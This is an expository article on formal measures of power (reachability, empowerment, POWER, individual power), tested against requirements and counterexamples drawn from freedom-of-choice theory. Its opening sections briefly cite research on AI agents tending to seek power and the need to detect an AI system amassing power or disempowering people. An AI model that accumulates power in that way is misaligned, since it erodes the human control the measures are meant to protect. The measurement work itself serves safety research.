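# Requirements and Counterexamples for a Formal Measure of Power

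## Power as an ability, and four ways to put a number on it

A formal measure of power is a formula that assigns a number to a situation to represent how much an agent in that situation can bring about. The agent can be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed several such formulas since 2005, and their results do not always agree. To choose among them, researchers state requirements (also called desiderata), which are properties that any acceptable measure of power should have. They then look for counterexamples, which are small imagined situations in which a formula violates a requirement. Economists used the same method earlier to study freedom of choice, and political scientists used it to study the power of voters.

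The formulas rest on an everyday idea of power as the ability to bring about what one might want. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which philosophers call the dispositional view. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with most goals, and handcuffs reduce power because they make most goals harder. A prisoner who happens to like her cell has what she wants, but she has little power because she could not leave if she changed her mind. A measure of power therefore has to cover goals that the agent does not hold and actions that it may never take.

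Some comparisons of power need no number. Under the simplest definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), one situation gives an agent at least as much power as another if the agent can bring about everything in it that they could bring about in the other. Someone with keys to the library and the laboratory has more power than someone with only the library key. But the definition does not rank someone with only the library key against someone with keys to the laboratory and the archive, because each can enter a place the other cannot. A number ranks every pair of situations, so whoever proposes one has to justify those rankings.

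A number would also make it possible to track power over time. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want this in order to recognise an AI system that is amassing power, and to measure how much power people retain as they hand over decisions in many small, unremarkable-looking steps. The same concern with loss of human control shapes the definition in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), where to have power is "to retain the ability to make outcomes different". Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, adds a more practical motive. If a factory robot spills paint, the mess hinders many objectives at once, so a drop in ability across many goals can reveal damage that nobody thought to forbid.

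### A room with two doors

Researchers usually define their measures on a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a situation as states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. A small example can show how the measures work. An agent is in a room with two doors, the left leading to a garden and the right to a cellar. The model has three states (room, garden, cellar) and two actions. In the room, one action always takes the agent to the garden and the other always takes it to the cellar. In the garden and the cellar, both actions leave the agent where it is.

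A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each state. Only the choice of door makes a difference here, so there are in effect two policies. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a number for how well it serves that goal. The discount rate, gamma (γ), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps away for 0.81.

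Suppose a goal assigns a reward of 0.8 to the room, 0.3 to the garden and 0.6 to the cellar, with γ = 0.9. An agent that goes to the cellar receives 0.8 at once and 0.6 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.8 + 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.8 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2. Going to the garden gives 0.8 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.5. The larger total, 6.2, is the goal's attainable utility in the room, which is the value the agent would get by pursuing the goal with the best policy.

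### Reachability

The simplest measure is the number of states an agent can reach. From the room, the agent can reach two permanent outcomes, so the count is 2, or 3 if we choose to include the room itself.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a graded version. For a starting state x and a target state y,

R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γ^N,

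where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. If y is out of reach, N is infinite and the term is 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y. In the two-door room the undiscounted reachability of the garden is 1 and that of the cellar is 1, which again adds up to 2. With γ = 0.9 each outcome counts 0.9, because it lies one step away, and the sum is 1.8.

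Krakovna and colleagues wanted to penalise robots for needless damage, and a counterexample shaped their formula. A simple penalty is 1 − R, where R is the reachability of some baseline state, such as the starting state, from the current one. This "unreachability" penalty is at its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. They tested the problem in a small grid world where a box stands in the agent's way. Pushing the box into a corner strands it there for good. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position. Both moves receive a penalty of 1, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to choose the careful one.

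Their replacement, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1 / number of states) × the sum, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Pushing the box into the corner now incurs a larger penalty, because every arrangement with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable. In the two-door room example, suppose the agent has walked into the garden, the baseline is the room, and γ is still 0.9. The reachability of the room has fallen from 1 to 0 and that of the cellar from 0.9 to 0, while the garden has become easier to reach, which counts as no loss. The average loss over the three places is 1.9 / 3, or about 0.63. Unlike plain reachability, which measures the power an agent has in one situation, relative reachability measures how much power it loses between two.

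### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure that needs no goals. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about a later state. In the notation of Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, who restate the original definition, the n-step empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = the maximum, over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, of I(A; S′),

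where A is the action sequence, S′ is the state n steps later, and I is the mutual information between them.

Mutual information is a reduction in uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let H(S′) be an observer's uncertainty about the later state, and H(S′ | A) the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns what the agent did. Then I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A). In the two-door room the action settles the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is 0 and I(A; S′) equals H(S′). If the agent takes the left door nine times in ten, the outcome is fairly predictable and H(S′) is about 0.47 bits. If it chooses each door half the time, H(S′) is 1 bit. This is the maximum over all action distributions, so the room's one-step empowerment is 1 bit. The room's empowerment is the same for longer sequences. With two steps there are four action sequences, but the second action has no effect,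 so the agent still ends up in one of two places.

The even split is used to score the room, not to predict how the agent will behave. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, explicitly warns about this, and the information carried by an agent's actual behaviour is a separate quantity. In worlds without chance, n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment is 0 bits if actions do nothing and log2 N bits if the agent has perfect control over N distinguishable states. Eight reliable doors would therefore give 3 bits.

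Two details of the definition affect the score even in this small world. First, many versions take the later state to be what the agent's own sensors register, because the original interest was in influence the agent can perceive. If the garden and the cellar are both pitch dark and feel the same, the sensors register one outcome and empowerment falls to 0 bits. Second, the score can depend on what the agent knows about its surroundings. Suppose someone swaps the destinations of the two doors at random each morning. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes a general, context-free empowerment, which averages over such circumstances before computing the information, from a context-dependent one, which computes it for each circumstance and then averages. With the swapped doors, the context-free version gives 0 bits, since each door leads to the garden half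 the time, while the context-dependent version still gives 1 bit.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues build the variety of possible goals directly into their measure, which they write in capitals to separate it from the everyday word. They take the attainable utility of a state for one goal and average it over a goal distribution, meaning the weights given to the different goals an agent might have:

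POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over goals R, of [V(s, R) − R(s)].

Here V(s, R) is the attainable utility of goal R in state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that subtracting R(s) keeps the agent from getting credit for its current state, which it can't control. The factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. The plain average, with neither adjustment, would give the room a score of 6.5 at γ = 0.9 and 66.5 at γ = 0.99, and would grow without limit.

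For the two-door room, let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. For any one goal, the best policy is to go to the outcome with the larger reward, M. The attainable utility is then R(room) + M × γ / (1 − γ). Subtracting R(room) and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ leaves M, whatever the discount rate, so the room's POWER is the expected value of M. The chance that both rewards fall below x is x², so this expected value is 2/3.

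Once the agent is in the garden, only one reward is left to collect, and the average of a single draw is 1/2. Turner and colleagues report the same two values, 1/2 for a state with no exit and 2/3 for a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places. The choice adds 1/6. An agent that had to commit to a door before learning its goal would also score 1/2, so the extra 1/6 comes from being able to fit the action to the goal.

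The figure 2/3 depends on the goal distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on a single goal that gives 1 to the garden and 0 elsewhere, the room and the garden both have a POWER of 1, and the agent loses no POWER by walking into the garden. Turner and colleagues point out this dependence, and note that some distributions give the maximum score even to a dead end.

### Individual power

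Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want a measure that an AI system could use to protect the power of the people around it. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. In their approach a goal is a condition on the world, represented by the set of states in which the condition holds. For each goal g they define a capability C(s, g):

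- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in state s;
- C(s, g) = 0 if it does not hold and s is a final state;
- otherwise C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C in the next state.

This is a discounted probability of attaining the goal. The probability comes from a model of how the person would act if she had that goal, mistakes included, so the formula does not assume the best policy. Individual power is then

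I(s) = log2 of the sum, over all goals g, of C(s, g)^ζ,

where the exponent zeta (ζ) is greater than 1 and the authors favour 2. They derive this form from a list of axioms.

If the two goals are the garden and the cellar and the person never picks the wrong door, each capability equals γ, and individual power is log2(2 × γ²). This approaches 1 bit as γ approaches 1. Heitzig and Potham require γ to be strictly below 1, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow γ = 1 for situations of limited length, which gives exactly 1 bit. At γ = 0.9, power is about 0.70 bits. A person who has no discount but takes the wrong door one time in ten also gets 0.70, because delay and unreliability lower capability in the same way.

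The score also depends on which goals are counted. Heitzig and Potham generally require "coverage", meaning that every state belongs to at least one possible goal. This guarantees that individual power never falls below 0. If each of the three states is a goal, the person has already attained one of them, the room, before she moves, and the score at γ near 1 is log2 3, about 1.58 bits. When they compare their measure with empowerment, they drop coverage and use only the final outcomes as goals, which gives the 1 bit.

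### What a counterexample can discredit

These are the scores for the two-door room and for the agent after it has gone through a door, calculated from the definitions above.

| Measure | In the room | After either door | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability (permanent outcomes, no discount) | 2 | 1 | outcomes |
| Empowerment | 1 | 0 | bits |
| POWER (independent uniform rewards) | 2/3 | 1/2 | average reward, from 0 to 1 |
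| Individual power (outcomes as goals, γ near 1) | 1 | 0 | bits |

All four measures fall when the agent gives up its choice, as expected. Their units differ, so a 2 on one measure can't be compared with a 2/3 on another. Their scales also don't share a zero: an agent with no choice left has 0 bits of empowerment but a POWER of 1/2, because the place where it is stuck will, on average, half satisfy a randomly chosen goal. We can still compare how the measures rank situations, and in harder cases than this one the rankings differ.

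When a measure violates a requirement, one of the two must be given up, and logic alone does not determine which. In the case of the box, Krakovna and colleagues kept the requirement that greater losses should get greater scores and gave up the unreachability penalty. In the case of coverage, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues kept the formula and dropped the requirement, because for their purposes a situation in which a person has attained a goal before anyone acts is trivial. They accept that individual power can now fall to minus infinity when no goal is attainable.

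Heitzig and Potham also require a strong aversion to inequality when combining the power of several people into one figure, and they admit that the consequences may seem extreme. For one setting of their parameter, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to seven others who start with 1 bit each. A critic could treat that as a counterexample to the requirement, which Heitzig and Potham defend by appeal to minimal individual rights. Such disputes depend on whether the verdict about the case is more certain than the general principle, and people can reasonably differ on that.

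Six requirements account for most of the disagreement among the measures:

- An agent that gains an option and loses none should not lose power.
- Control that works dependably should count for more than control that works only some of the time, which Heitzig and Potham adopt as an axiom.
- The score should not depend on someone's prior choice of goals, a condition that empowerment meets by leaving goals out and that POWER and individual power do not meet as they stand.
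- The score should stay the same when someone describes the same situation in more or less detail, and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham, contains a warning that a list of goals made up of single states would fail here.
- Rankings should not reverse merely because the analyst looks further ahead, and Turner and colleagues fault empowerment for needing an arbitrary number of steps.
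- The score should fit the agent as it is, with its errors and its gaps in knowledge, which is why *Active Inference* (2026) separates the control an agent could have in principle from the control it believes it has.

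## Does adding an option always add power?

The requirement that an agent should not lose power by gaining an option looks the safest of the six. Someone who holds two keys and receives a third can still enter every room she could enter before. Economists have studied this idea since the late 1970s as part of a theory of freedom of choice. They compare opportunity sets, which are lists of options from which a person will pick one, to decide which set offers more freedom. In the two-door room, the opportunity set is {garden, cellar}.

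The requirement has a weak and a strict form. Under weak monotonicity, a set never offers less freedom than any part of it. Under strict monotonicity, a set always offers more freedom than any smaller part of it, whatever the extra options are. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, the economists Puppe and Xu call weak monotonicity uncontroversial and expect every sensible ranking to satisfy it. They treat strict monotonicity as one position among several and adopt a milder condition, that every set contains at least one "essential" option, meaning one whose removal would reduce freedom.

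Under dominance, an agent's power should not fall when it swaps one of its options for a better one, and should rise if the agent might have a use for the improvement. Unlike monotonicity, dominance requires goals or preferences, because we need them to judge which option is better.

### Why unused options can have value

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, explained why a person might want options that she may never use. Suppose she must book a restaurant today for a dinner next week. One restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both. If she knew that she would want fish, the third restaurant would be no better for her than the fish restaurant. Kreps studied people who strictly prefer the third restaurant to each of the others. He proved that, under certain conditions, such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about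 her future tastes and scored each menu A by

V(A) = the sum, over possible future tastes, of the utility of the best option in A for that taste.

If both tastes are equally likely, and the meal she turns out to want is worth 1 and the other 0, each single-dish restaurant scores 1/2 and the third scores 1.

POWER has the same form, with goals, weighted by the goal distribution, in place of tastes and doors in place of dishes. The room's score of 2/3 is a sum of this kind. Any such sum satisfies weak monotonicity, because adding a dish to a menu never makes the best available dish worse for any taste. It does not satisfy strict monotonicity, because a dish that is not the best for any taste adds nothing to the sum.

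In Kreps's model, a person's ranking of menus does not determine a single set of tastes. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) obtains an essentially unique set by having the person rank a richer collection of options. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer commitment. A dieter, for example, might prefer a restaurant without desserts to one with a longer menu that includes them. This is a reason to separate the value of a menu from the power it gives, because she can still order everything else when desserts are on the menu, provided that she sticks to her plan.

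### How three mild axioms lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked what follows from three axioms that each look plausible:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Simple monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
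- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They proved that only ranking by the number of options meets these conditions.

Four ways to travel are enough to sketch the proof. By indifference, {walk} ties with {train}, and adding the bicycle to both gives a tie between {walk, bicycle} and {train, bicycle}. {bicycle} also ties with {boat}, and adding the train to both gives a tie between {train, bicycle} and {train, boat}. By transitivity, {walk, bicycle} ties with {train, boat}. The same steps work for any two pairs and then for larger sets of equal size. For sets of unequal size, simple monotonicity puts {walk, bicycle} above {walk}. Adding the train to both puts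 {walk, bicycle, train} above {walk, train}, and therefore above every other pair.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". According to van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they saw their theorem as a kind of impossibility result and thought independence was the axiom to drop.

The theorem matters for measures of power because, in simple cases, all four measures depend only on the number of options. Suppose a room has n doors, each leading without fail to a different permanent outcome. The reachability count is then n, empowerment and individual power (with the outcomes as goals and γ near 1) are both log2 n, and POWER with independent uniform rewards is n / (n + 1). All four increase with n, so objections to counting options apply to them too, at least in these settings.

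### Near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu objected to their own result with an example, retold by van Hees, in which some options barely differ. By indifference, {train} ties with {blue car}. By independence, {train, red car} then ties with {blue car, red car}. But someone who can choose between a train and a car seems to have more freedom than someone who can choose only the colour of the car.

In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) proposed a measure for collections of species that handles such cases. The diversity of a set is the sum of the values of all attributes that at least one member has. Suppose that travelling by road and travelling by rail are each worth 5, every colour is worth 1, and the train is green. The train and the blue car then score 6 each on their own. The set {train, red car} scores 12, while {blue car, red car} scores only 7, because the second car adds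 only a new colour. Independence fails, as Pattanaik and Xu thought it should, and weak monotonicity holds as long as no attribute has a negative value. To use the measure, somebody has to choose the attributes and their values.

Some proposals use less information, only a measure of how far apart any two options are. They rank sets by their range, meaning the distance between their most different members. Van Hees objects that a person who may voice only the most extreme political opinions would then have as much freedom of speech as someone who may also voice everything in between. Marlies Ahlert, who proposed a ranking of this sort, accepts that consequence on the grounds that the extreme opinions mainly determine this kind of freedom.

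Van Hees also tried to repair independence directly. In his version, if two sets tie and both receive the same new option, the set from which the option is more distant comes out ahead. If one set is already ahead, and the new option is at least as distant from it as from the other, it stays ahead. He first took the distance between an option and a set to be the distance to the set's nearest member. Consider holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks, and assume that all single-option sets tie:

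- Start with {1} and {4} and add 3 to both. Three weeks is further from one week than from four, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}. Now add 2, which is one week away from the nearest member of each set. Hence {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
- Start with {1} and {4} again and add 2 to both. Now {2, 4} beats {1, 2}. Adding 3, which is again one week away from each set, gives the result that {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

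The two results contradict each other, so no ranking satisfies both axioms. Van Hees reached the same impossibility using the distance to the farthest member. He says the problem arises because each of these distances depends on only one member of the set.

How POWER and empowerment treat near-duplicate options depends on their settings. Suppose a third door leads to a second garden almost identical to the first. If rewards are independent, POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4, as though the second garden were a new place. If every goal in the distribution rewards both gardens equally, POWER stays at 2/3. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits if the agent's sensors can tell the gardens apart, however slightly they differ, and stays at 1 bit if they cannot.

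### Worthless options

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that counting options ignores what people want. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk. Each case offers one option, so counting assigns both the same freedom, which Sen found absurd. The example is also evidence against simple monotonicity, because permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who may already walk. Accounting for the diversity of options does not help, since hopping is very different from walking.

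Sen's remedy was to consult the person's own preferences, but that alone would count the prisoner who likes her cell as free. In 1982 Jones and Sugden proposed using the preferences that a reasonable person in the same position might have. On their account, an option is significant in a set if at least one reasonable preference ranks it above every other option in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged.

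Jones and Sugden also proved that these two principles conflict with indifference between no-choice situations. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Then {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}, because walking is significant. {hop} offers as much as {walk}, because neither offers a choice, and {walk} offers as much as {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant. So {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself, and at least one of the three principles must be rejected.

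Empowerment and POWER violate different requirements. Empowerment is 0 bits for every single-option set and 1 bit for {walk, hop}, so adding hopping to {walk} adds a full bit even if hopping is worthless. If every goal in the distribution favours walking, POWER is higher for {walk} than for {hop}, and adding hopping to {walk} doesn't increase it. Van Hees defends the first approach, at least for freedom. He thinks preferences affect how valuable freedom is, but that we can determine how much freedom someone has without considering preferences. The second approach fits better if power means the ability to achieve a range of goals, because an option that isn't best for any of those goals doesn't help achieve them.

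Another choice is whether to count the useful options or average their benefits. Puppe and Xu analyse a rule that pools two sets, identifies the essential options in the pool, and gives the higher rank to the set that contributes more of them. Suppose one set contains three old cars, each with some merit that the others lack, a second contains a train ticket and a boat ticket, and a third contains a new car that is better than all three old cars in every respect. The old cars beat the tickets by three essential options to two, and the tickets beat the new car by two to one. But the new car beats the old cars by one to zero, because no old car is essential once the new one is available. This ranking is a cycle, which cannot occur under a measure that gives every set a number, as Kreps's formula and POWER do.

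### A third door

We can test the four measures by adding a third door to the two-door room. The new door might lead to the garden or the cellar with equal probability, or it might lead to a new place, the attic, either always or only one time in a million. The table gives the scores, calculated with the same settings as before. For individual power, we assume the person always picks the best door for her goal.

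| Third door | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Garden or cellar, by coin flip | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Attic one time in a million, otherwise garden | 3 | 1.0000003 | 2/3 + 0.00000004 | 1 + less than a trillionth |
| Attic always | 3 | 1.58 | 3/4 | 1.58 |

The coin-flip door is a new action with a different effect from either old door, but it adds nothing to any score. That seems right, since an agent in the two-door room could already toss a coin to choose a door. So strict monotonicity is too strong a requirement on actions, even for an agent that makes no mistakes.

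A door that leads to the attic only one time in a million is a counterexample to plain counting. The count rises as much as it would for a door that always leads there, although the agent has gained almost nothing. The graded reachability of Krakovna and colleagues, summed over the three outcomes, rises only from 2 to 2.000001. Individual power rises least, because its formula squares the one-in-a-million capability.

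The measures also differ on dominance. Suppose the cellar is damp, so that its reward is uniform between 0 and 1/2 while the garden's is uniform between 0 and 1. The room's POWER is then 13/24, or about 0.54. If the builder dries the cellar and makes it as attractive as the garden, POWER rises to 2/3. Empowerment stays at 1 bit, and so does individual power if the only goals are to be in the garden and to be in the cellar, because Heitzig and Potham require the measure to depend only on the levels of capability, not on which goals they belong to. For individual power to reflect the improvement, an analyst has to add goals that only a dry cellar satisfies, such as having somewhere to store books.

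### Exact conditions for a gain

Whether a new action raises empowerment depends on how far its effects differ from what the agent's actions produce already. Information theorists measure the difference with a quantity called divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over outcomes,

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over outcomes x, of P(x) × log2(P(x) / Q(x)).

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and infinite if P allows an outcome that Q rules out.

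Let C be the agent's current empowerment, and let r be the distribution of outcomes when the agent uses the mix of actions that achieves C. Every action in that mix has a divergence of exactly C from r, and no available action has a larger one. Suppose the agent shifts a small share ε of its choices to a new action with outcome distribution P, whose divergence from r is D(P ‖ r). The information its actions carry about outcomes then changes by about ε × (D(P ‖ r) − C). Adding the action therefore increases empowerment if and only if D(P ‖ r) is greater than C.

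In the two-door room, C is 1 bit, and the garden and the cellar each have probability 1/2 under r. The coin-flip door has a divergence of 0. A door that leads to the garden nine times in ten and otherwise to the cellar has a divergence of 0.53 bits, which is still too little to raise empowerment. Any door that sometimes leads to the attic has infinite divergence, because the attic has probability 0 under r. Adding such a door raises empowerment, but the condition doesn't determine the size of the gain, which is tiny for the one-in-a-million door.

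POWER rises if and only if the new option is strictly better than every existing option for a group of goals that has positive weight in the distribution. Turner and colleagues express an agent's options as visit distributions, which record how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state. They call an option non-dominated if some reward function and discount rate make it strictly better than all the others. The coin-flip door's visit distribution is halfway between those of the other two doors, so for any goal at least one of them is as good. No choice of goal distribution can make that door add POWER. A non-dominated option adds POWER only if the distribution gives weight to the goals that favour it. (Turner and colleagues also compare situations where one contains a copy of the other's options with different states in them, which takes more than adding an option.)

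When the existing doors are unreliable, a new door can raise POWER without raising empowerment. Suppose there are three doors, one each for the garden, the cellar and the attic. Each leads to its own place with probability 0.8 and to each of the other two with probability 0.1. The optimal mix uses the doors equally, so r gives each place a probability of 1/3, and empowerment is 0.66 bits. Now add a door that leads to the garden or the cellar with equal probability and never to the attic. Its divergence from r is 0.58 bits, which is less than 0.66, so empowerment stays the same. But the new door is useful to an agent that wants to avoid the attic, since every old door leads there at least one time in ten. With independent uniform rewards, POWER rises from 0.675 to about 0.677.

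Suppose the builder then adds a door that always leads to the attic. Empowerment is now 0.988 bits without the garden-or-cellar door and 1 bit with it, so a door that added nothing when there were fewer alternatives now adds 0.012 bits. This violates a requirement that Puppe and Xu treat as very basic, that an option essential in a set must also be essential in every subset that contains it. POWER satisfies the requirement because an option that is best for some goals is still best for them when other options are removed.

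In one-off choices like these, though, any door that raises empowerment also raises POWER with independent uniform rewards. A door cannot raise empowerment if the agent could reproduce its effects by choosing at random among the old doors. Any other door is strictly best for a range of reward functions, so adding it raises POWER.

### When other people respond to the new option

So far the agent's surroundings have stayed the same when it gained an option, but other people may change their behaviour in response. Suppose Ann can lend Ben some money. If she doesn't, each ends up with 1. If she lends and Ben repays her, each gets 2. If she lends and Ben keeps the money, Ann gets 0 and Ben gets 3.

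Once Ben has the loan, keeping it gives him 3 and repaying it gives him 2, so he keeps it if he cares only about his own payoff. Ann foresees this and doesn't lend, so Ben ends up with 1. If Ben couldn't keep the money, Ann would lend, because she would get 2 instead of 1, and Ben would also get 2. Having the option to keep the money therefore halves his payoff.

The result depends on what Ann knows. If Ben gained the option to keep the money and she didn't know, she would lend and he could take 3. He loses because she responds to the option, and he would lose even if he never made a mistake. In a related puzzle, a member of a voting body can gain votes but lose power on some indices.

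Whether this is a counterexample to weak monotonicity depends on what we count as an option. Monotonicity fails for actions, because Ben gains one and his expected payoff falls, but it does not fail for outcomes. If Ben can betray Ann, the only outcome he can get is no loan, and if he cannot, the only outcome is a repaid loan. Neither set of outcomes contains the other, so weak monotonicity does not determine how to rank them.

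The scores depend on how an analyst models Ann. If the model includes her response, Ben has one reachable outcome and 0 bits of empowerment whether or not he can betray her, so neither score reflects his loss. If the analyst assumes that Ann always lends, Ben's empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit when he becomes able to betray her, although he actually ends up poorer. Heitzig and Potham's measure also takes a model of other people's behaviour as an input, so an analyst using it faces the same choice.

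A further option can also undo the damage. Suppose Ben can leave a deposit of 2 with a third party, which he forfeits if he keeps Ann's money. Keeping the money now gives him 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 he gets by repaying. Ann can see this, so she lends, and both end up with 2.

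## Should dependable control count for more than unreliable control?

Most real actions, such as applying for a job or getting a medical treatment, are more reliable than a door that leads to the attic one time in a million but less reliable than a door that always leads there. A measure of power therefore has to put a value on partial reliability.

The weak form of this requirement is that making an action more reliable must not lower an agent's power. The strong form compares agents with the same total chance of success and gives more power to the one whose chances are concentrated on fewer outcomes. For example, someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty should have more power than someone who can choose any of four outcomes but has only a 1/2 chance of bringing it about. Heitzig and Potham's reliability preference axiom is the strong form.

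### Doors that work nine times in ten

Suppose each door in the two-door room leads to its own place with probability 0.9 and to the other place with probability 0.1. The number of reachable outcomes is still 2, so plain counting ignores the change. The other scores, calculated with the same settings as before, all fall:

- Summed reachability falls from 2 to 1.8, because each place now contributes 0.9.
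- Individual power with ζ = 2 falls from 1 bit to log2(2 × 0.81), or 0.696 bits.
- POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.633. Such a door is equivalent to one that works perfectly with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent to one of the two places at random, which gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2.
- Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.531 bits. An observer who knows which door the agent took is still uncertain about the outcome, by 0.469 bits.

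An agent with perfect doors could copy the unreliable ones by deliberately taking the wrong door one time in ten. It can therefore produce every lottery (probability distribution over outcomes) that the agent with unreliable doors can produce, and more. This gives it more power under the simplest definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which compares the sets of lotteries that agents can produce. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* adds that measures which never fall when the set grows can disagree only about pairs where neither set contains the other.

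The weak requirement needs care because "more reliable" presupposes an intended outcome. Suppose the signs on the two doors are swapped, so that the door marked "garden" always leads to the cellar and the door marked "cellar" always leads to the garden. An agent who knows this has full control. A repairer then makes each door lead to the place on its sign half the time. Judged by the signs, both doors have become more reliable, but the agent has lost all control, and empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. A safer requirement is that power must not fall if the agent can still do everything it could do before.

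Empowerment also depends on where failures lead. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person who pursues one of two goals, attains it with probability 0.9, and otherwise ends up in a failure state that is the same for both goals. An observer of the outcome learns 0.9 bits about which goal she pursued, and the room's empowerment is also 0.9 bits. This is higher than 0.531 bits because the failure state cannot be mistaken for success at the other goal. Individual power is 0.696 bits in both versions, since it depends only on the chance of success.

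### Two certain doors or four unreliable ones

The strong requirement is a harder test. Suppose there are four places: the garden, the cellar, the attic and the balcony. One agent has two doors, one that always leads to the garden and one that always leads to the cellar. A second agent also has two doors, one leading to the garden or the cellar with equal probability and the other to the attic or the balcony with equal probability. A third agent has four doors, each leading to a different place with probability 0.7 and to each of the other three with probability 0.1.

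The last column of the table gives the break-even reliability, how often each of the four doors would have to lead to its own place for the third agent to match the first agent's score. All figures are calculated from the definitions.

| Measure | Two certain doors | Two coin-toss doors | Four doors at 0.7 | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of reachable outcomes | 2 | 4 | 4 | none (four doors always score higher) |
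| Summed reachability | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| POWER (independent uniform rewards) | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.680 | 0.67 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2), bits | 1 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.71 |
| Empowerment, bits | 1 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.81 |

The coin-toss doors test the strong requirement because the chances of reaching each place add up to 2 in both of the first two rooms. Counting violates the requirement outright. Summed reachability and empowerment violate it by giving the two rooms equal scores. The rooms have equal empowerment because an observer can always tell from the outcome which coin-toss door the agent took. Randomness lowers empowerment only if it makes the effects of different actions harder to tell apart.

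The requirement does not settle whether four doors that each work with probability 0.7 should rank above two that always work. Summed reachability ranks the four doors first because their chances add up to 2.8, against 2 for the reliable pair. POWER also ranks the four doors first, because it averages rewards. The best of four places is worth 0.8 on average, and the best of two is worth 2/3. Each door at 0.7 is equivalent to one that leads to its own place with probability 0.6 and otherwise to one of the four places at random. The four doors therefore have a POWER of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.68, slightly more than the reliable pair's 2/3.

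Empowerment is lower for the four doors because their unreliability subtracts 1.357 bits from the 2 bits that four perfect doors would give, leaving 0.643. Individual power squares each probability, so a door that works with probability 0.7 counts as 0.49 of a certain one, and four of them count as 1.96 certain doors, just short of 2. Individual power would favor the four doors if the exponent ζ were below about 1.94.

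*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* requires a measure to track "steering, not luck", and faults POWER on this point. When a door leads to the wrong place, POWER still counts the reward the agent finds there, which contributes 0.12 of the four doors' 0.68. But subtracting 1/2, the score of an agent with no choice, leaves 0.18 for the four doors and 0.167 for the two certain ones, so luck does not explain why the four doors rank higher.

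Whether dependable control should count for more depends on the goal distribution. Sher's *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* studies judges who value flexibility and have no prior bias towards any outcome. Their scores have the same form as POWER with a goal distribution that treats all outcomes alike. In one example with three outcomes, one judge expects to want exactly one of them, and the other expects to want any outcome except one. The first judge scores one menu 2/3 and another 7/9, while the second scores them 1 and 8/9, so they rank the menus in opposite orders. The menus would get these scores if the first offered two certain options and the second offered three options that each succeed with probability 7/9.

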